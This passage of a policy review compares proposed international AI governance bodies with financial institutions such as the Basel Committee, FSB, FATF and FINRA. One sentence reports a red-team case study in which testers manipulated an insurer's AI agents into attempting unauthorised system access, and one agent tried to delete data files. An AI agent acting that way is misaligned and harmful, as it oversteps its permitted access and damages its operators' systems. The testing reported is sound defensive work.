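*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four models, compared with seven in Maas and Villalobos. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, as the IPCC does. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance, with ICAO, the IAEA and FATF as precedents. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology, and an AI Safety Project would pool research, as CERN does.

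This scheme groups FATF with the IAEA because each handles both standards and monitoring. The FSB has no obvious place, since none of the four models is mainly for managing crises. The classification of a financial body therefore depends a good deal on who draws the categories. Ho, Trager and Allison Carnegie worked on both this paper and the IAIO proposal, so FATF's appearance in both is weaker support for FATF as a model than it seems.

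Ho and colleagues acknowledged that their governance organisation would have to persuade states to join, keep up with fast-changing risks and avoid taking on too much. They also said existing bodies might fill some of the roles.

Two later reviews are narrower. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, examined 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Her discussion of institutions mentions financial standard-setters only in a list of precedents. She searched for nuclear terms, so her review does not measure how often researchers study finance.

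Hatz's conclusion is more useful here than her sample. She found that an analogy between two very different fields can still supply concepts, show which approaches failed and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. For example, the Basel Committee's record before the crisis of 2007–09 could serve as a warning even to people who don't want to copy the committee. Hatz also repeats the usual cautions about single historical cases, which never show what would have happened otherwise.

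In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed what proposals made since 2023 would require in an agreement, and referred readers to Maas and Villalobos for the institutions. They found wide differences. Most proposals regulate models above some amount of training computation, but the suggested thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. The IAIO's example of 10²⁴ falls within that range.

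This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy FATF, because an AI counterpart would need something like the 40 recommendations and 11 outcomes that FATF's assessors measure countries against. Trager and colleagues accept this and make their plan conditional on sufficient agreement about minimum standards. Testing methods were also immature. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI institute as saying in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. An international body could still check whether a country has a competent regulator, but it would know less about whether the systems that regulator approved were safe.

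Their own proposal is a treaty with a computing threshold, under which an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. It partly resembles the financial model, because specialised agencies would work through a network, but the treaty and the power to halt a project go well beyond anything the Basel Committee, the FSB or FATF has.

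Maas and Villalobos concluded that most of the proposals they reviewed are vague and do not specify the features an institution would need to secure AI's benefits and limit its risks. They did not systematically assess the models' effectiveness, and they called for research to identify which ones can reduce risk in practice. They suggested starting from literature that includes evidence that many treaties have failed to achieve their purposes, and work arguing that even non-binding norms can be effective.

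## Microsoft's case studies (2024): how Basel, the FSB and FATF work

The experts who contributed to *Global Governance* met for a one-day workshop on Microsoft's Redmond campus in October 2023, then wrote the case studies, including Skinner's on finance. The political scientist Julia Morse compared all the institutions, and Microsoft wrote the opening chapter.

A new AI institution would also regulate Microsoft, which develops AI and rents out computing power that others use to train theirs. In the opening chapter, Microsoft recommends that governments license the providers of computing power for the most capable models. These providers would have to check who their largest customers are, as banks must under money-laundering rules. Licensing would cost Microsoft money, but it would probably weigh more heavily on smaller rivals. Microsoft also wants companies to answer to their home governments,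 because many countries may fear that more intrusive inspections would leak sensitive information. Trager and colleagues preferred national regulators for much the same reason, so Microsoft's interest in the outcome is not a reason to dismiss the argument. Still, the opening chapter is a policy proposal from an interested party, and the experts' chapters are better evidence about the institutions.

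### Four functions

Microsoft sorts the institutions by four functions that it thinks AI governance also needs:

| Function | Institutions |
|---|---|
| Monitoring and managing global risks | FSB, IAEA |
| Setting standards and helping states apply them | Basel Committee, FSB, FATF, IAEA, ICAO |
| Building scientific consensus | IPCC |
| Widening access to technology and skills | CERN, IAEA |

Maas and Villalobos put FATF and the FSB under different models and left Basel out. Microsoft's case studies cover all three financial bodies together, which makes it easier to see what they share. Microsoft concluded that choosing functions matters more than choosing a single best analogy.

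The institutions in the standards row get states to comply in very different ways. According to Microsoft, the Basel Committee, the FSB and the IAEA rely on expectations and reputation, while FATF and ICAO monitor states more intensively. The IAEA's place in the first group is surprising, because its inspections can lead to action by the UN Security Council. The likely explanation is that the IAEA also sets reactor safety standards, which are mostly advisory, unlike its binding checks on nuclear material.

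Morse suggests how governments might choose among these institutions. If they disagree about whether AI is dangerous, they may first need something like the IPCC. If they agree on the dangers and good practice would avoid them, a standard-setter like Basel might work. If they expect some countries to ignore the standards, they need a body like FATF or ICAO, which leaves enforcement to others. But the choice could differ from one AI risk to another, since governments might agree about AI-assisted biological weapons while still arguing about loss of control. Morse accepts that they could create several bodies at once, and recommends starting where there is broad agreement.

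### From an agreement in Basel to a rule for banks

Basel III, which followed the 2007–09 financial crisis, is an example of a soft-law standard becoming law. Its rules cover how much capital banks must hold and whether they have enough cash and stable funding to survive a run.

Central bankers and supervisors negotiated the rules in the Basel Committee, which answers to a group of central bank governors and heads of supervision. No legislature took part. Morse thinks this helped the Committee act quickly. The G20 called for reform in November 2008, and the Committee adopted the main rules in 2010 without having to amend a treaty.

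Under the Basel Committee's charter, the Committee's conclusions have no legal force, but members commit to implementing its standards in full for their internationally active banks and may go further. FATF has a similar disclaimer and a similar commitment. A member that ignores a standard therefore breaks a commitment to the other members, but nobody can take it to court for that.

The next step is national rulemaking, where a standard can stall. In the United States, regulators must publish a draft and consider public comments before issuing a final rule. American regulators adopted the first parts of Basel III in 2013. The Committee completed the last part in December 2017 and, after a delay during the pandemic, asked members to apply it from January 2023. American regulators didn't publish their draft until July 2023. Banks campaigned hard against it, and in September 2024 Michael Barr,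 then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said he would recommend a version that raised capital requirements for the largest banks by about half as much as the original. The planned start date of July 2025 passed without a final rule. Skinner described the United States in 2024 as being in the last phases of implementing Basel III, which now looks optimistic.

This qualifies the argument that soft law is fast. The Committee took about two years to adopt the main rules, far less than the Uruguay round of trade talks took. But more than fourteen years after that first agreement, the largest economy on the Committee had still not finished applying the package. Officials who save time by avoiding a treaty may lose some of it in national rulemaking. AI officials who agreed on a safety test would face the same problem, and companies that lost the argument internationally could make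 it again at home.

### Three ways of reviewing members

After a country has written its rules, officials from other members check them. The three bodies do this differently.

The Basel Committee has run an assessment programme since 2012. Members report their progress for a public dashboard, and teams from several jurisdictions compare a member's rules with the standard and publish a grade. In December 2014 the Committee graded the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. Such a grade can embarrass a large member, but the EU kept using some of the exemptions that led to it.

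The FSB runs two types of review. A thematic review examines one subject across its members, and Skinner notes that it may cover areas where no international standard exists yet. The FSB's October 2026 thematic review, for example, dealt with public backstop funding, which is public money that authorities can use when they wind up a failing bank. A country review examines one member, following up on recommendations from the IMF and World Bank's assessments of that country's financial sector, and can cover other topical issues.

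FATF's mutual evaluations cover both laws and results. Assessors read the legislation a country supplies. To assess effectiveness, a team visits the country and asks for evidence that its measures work. FATF publishes all the reports. The IMF and the World Bank also assess countries and help those with weaker authorities improve.

The effectiveness assessment is probably the most useful part to copy for AI. A country could pass an excellent law on licensing AI models but give the regulator no engineers. A comparison of legal texts would miss this problem, but assessors would find it if they visited the regulator and asked to see its last ten model evaluations.

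### Does FATF's system work?

Microsoft calls FATF's peer review "nimble and effective at advancing standards adoption", especially when failure has commercial and reputational consequences. But Skinner writes that FATF has historically found it harder than Basel to secure widespread compliance.

The two judgements are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Skinner compares FATF with the Basel Committee, whose standards are mainly for countries that are home to large international banks. Money launderers operate in many more places, including countries whose authorities lack the staff or the will to stop them. FATF has had to be flexible to keep these countries involved, so it asks each one to identify its own risks and concentrate on the worst. FATF could therefore have changed more laws than Basel and still have a lower rate of compliance. Microsoft's sentence alone doesn't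 show how difficult this wider task has been.

Microsoft's sentence also credits peer review with some results that FATF's lists may have produced. FATF has published its black and grey lists since 2010 and updates them three times a year. The lists are officially not coercive, but according to Morse's book *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), banks elsewhere typically charge clients from listed countries more and take longer to process their transactions. This hurts banks in the listed countries, which gives their governments a reason to act. Morse considers this market enforcement extremely effective at improving compliance.

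*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an IMF working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimated the effect of listing using data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. A machine-learning method selected which other influences on capital flows to control for. Capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was on the grey list. This very large effect supports Morse's account of why governments take the lists seriously, but listing may not have caused all of it. FATF lists countries because they have problems, and investors may have been reacting partly to those.

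The study includes little on whether listing reduces crime, which is hard to measure. Skinner cites estimates that criminals launder between 2% and 5% of global GDP every year. That range is so wide that laundering could fall by a quarter, from 4% to 3%, without anyone being able to tell.

Morse also argues that an institution's legal authority is a poor guide to its influence. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006 (her chapter says 1996). FATF has no treaty, yet it has spread its recommendations to about 200 economies, and the Security Council has included some of them in its resolutions. The comparison is tilted in FATF's favor, because a government that wants nuclear weapons will withstand far more pressure than one that merely has weak banking laws. AI may be closer to the nuclear case if governments come to regard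 the most capable systems as essential to their security. Morse warns that reputation works less well when states' interests diverge.

An AI list would also need someone to enforce it. FATF can rely on banks because they already screen their customers and risk penalties if they handle criminal money. The nearest equivalents for AI are chip makers and the companies that rent out computing power, which could refuse customers from listed countries. But they would lose sales by doing so, and they would have much less reason than banks to follow the list unless their own governments punished them for ignoring it.

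### Skinner's case for and against the financial bodies

Skinner gives four reasons why the financial bodies exist. They try to prevent regulatory arbitrage, they share information that a single regulator would miss, and they put pressure on members that fall behind. They also let regulators get to know one another before a crisis, when they may have to act together within days. She thinks the system has been fairly good at coordinating principles and ideas, and that soft law adapts faster than formal institutions.

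Skinner's main objection is that the people who write the standards are not accountable to voters. National legislatures did not authorise these bodies, yet the standards can end up in national law and impose large costs on private companies. The public can comment on drafts but struggles to find out who sits in the working groups, so it cannot judge the members' interests. She argues that this opacity makes it easy for outside groups to capture the process, and she expects more challenges to its legitimacy as standards become stricter.

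The American experience with Basel III suggests that the lack of accountability is less serious than it sounds, at least for large countries. Regulators had to defend the agreement in public, and opponents forced them to reconsider it. However, such opposition does not solve the problem of capture, because the most effective opponents were the banks.

Capture could be a greater danger in AI because much of the expertise is inside the companies. Microsoft proposes that a network of government AI safety institutes should define safeguards with experts from industry, universities and civil society, on the model of ICAO's technical panels. Regulators may have no alternative to such panels, but Skinner's criticism applies directly to them. A new body could at least publish the panel members' names and employers. Microsoft closes with six lessons, which include a recommendation that governments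 collaborate with other stakeholders but don't mention accountability or capture.

Skinner is also cautious about the FSB's early-warning work, which Microsoft presents as a model for monitoring AI risks. The FSB publishes papers on emerging dangers, but she finds it "difficult to say what the impact of this work product is". Its predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, began analysing risks to the whole financial system in 1999, but the 2008 financial crisis still happened. Governments may have ignored good warnings, so an AI body would need some way to make them respond.

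### The FSB's own work on AI

In June 2026 the FSB published a draft for comment, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which sets out 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial institutions. Four cover how the whole organisation is run, including the board's responsibility for AI. The others cover individual uses of AI, including how to test a system, how much human supervision it needs and what to do if an outside supplier fails. The FSB calls the practices a "menu" and expects small firms with low-risk uses to choose only the relevant ones.

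The practices are less binding than the standards in Skinner's chapter. The FSB said they were not meant to establish an international standard. It addressed them to financial institutions and encourages their boards to consult them, so member countries have made no commitment that a peer review could check. But *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a client note from the law firm Skadden, says the practices are likely to influence supervisors and advises firms to compare their own arrangements with them.

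The consultation was more open than Skinner's general description might suggest. The respondents listed by FSB (2026) include the American Bankers Association and the Association of German Banks, but also the AI Standards Lab and the Alliance for Financial Inclusion. The final report came out on 15 October, four months after the draft. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), it keeps the 12 voluntary practices and covers AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers in more detail. In one of its case studies, testers at a large life insurer manipulated AI agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files.

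Orrick (2026) reported that the FSB did not develop its June practices to address the risks of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, although it thought some of the practices would help institutions respond to those risks. The FSB's chair separately cautioned ministers about frontier AI in August, in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026). Muncaster (2026), in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, described it as a warning about cyber risks.

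This division of work follows from the FSB's mandate. The FSB can warn finance ministers that a new model might help criminals attack banks, and it can advise banks on their defences. Its members regulate banks and markets and generally have no authority over how an AI company trains or releases a model. Bremmer and Suleyman's Geotechnology Stability Board would need different members to have that authority. The FSB's AI work is therefore a good example of a financial regulator dealing with a new technology, but it provides little evidence about how an FSB for AI would perform.

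### An American proposal based on FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI, modelled on another financial body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

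FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, funded by the brokerage firms it oversees and supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. It is a very different precedent from Basel, the FSB or FATF. It deals with companies in one country, and American law requires most brokers that serve the public to join it. It can fine brokers or expel them from the industry, whereas the international bodies cannot penalise companies.

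Under Hassabis's plan, companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, companies would have to take part to release a model in the United States. That requirement would give the body a sanction that none of the three international networks has.

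In their Council on Foreign Relations article, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy support the general idea but see several problems. They compare AI companies that fund their own evaluators to the securities issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 crisis. FINRA addresses this conflict of interest by having more public governors than industry representatives on its board, though critics worry that the public members' own interests can shift over time. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would go further and bar AI companies from funding the writing of safety specifications. Industry would pay for shared testing equipment instead.

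A body that tested unreleased models from every leading company would face some problems that FINRA does not. It would be a prime target for spies, whereas FINRA's examinations do not produce national security secrets. A FINRA examiner can also check a broker's accounts against known rules, but scientists have not agreed on how to measure what a frontier model can do, and a certificate may be out of date as soon as the company changes the system.

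The authors also expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. A network modeled on Basel could reduce that reluctance by letting those governments help write the standards. Each country would still need a regulator to apply them to companies, and a body like FINRA could do this in the United States.
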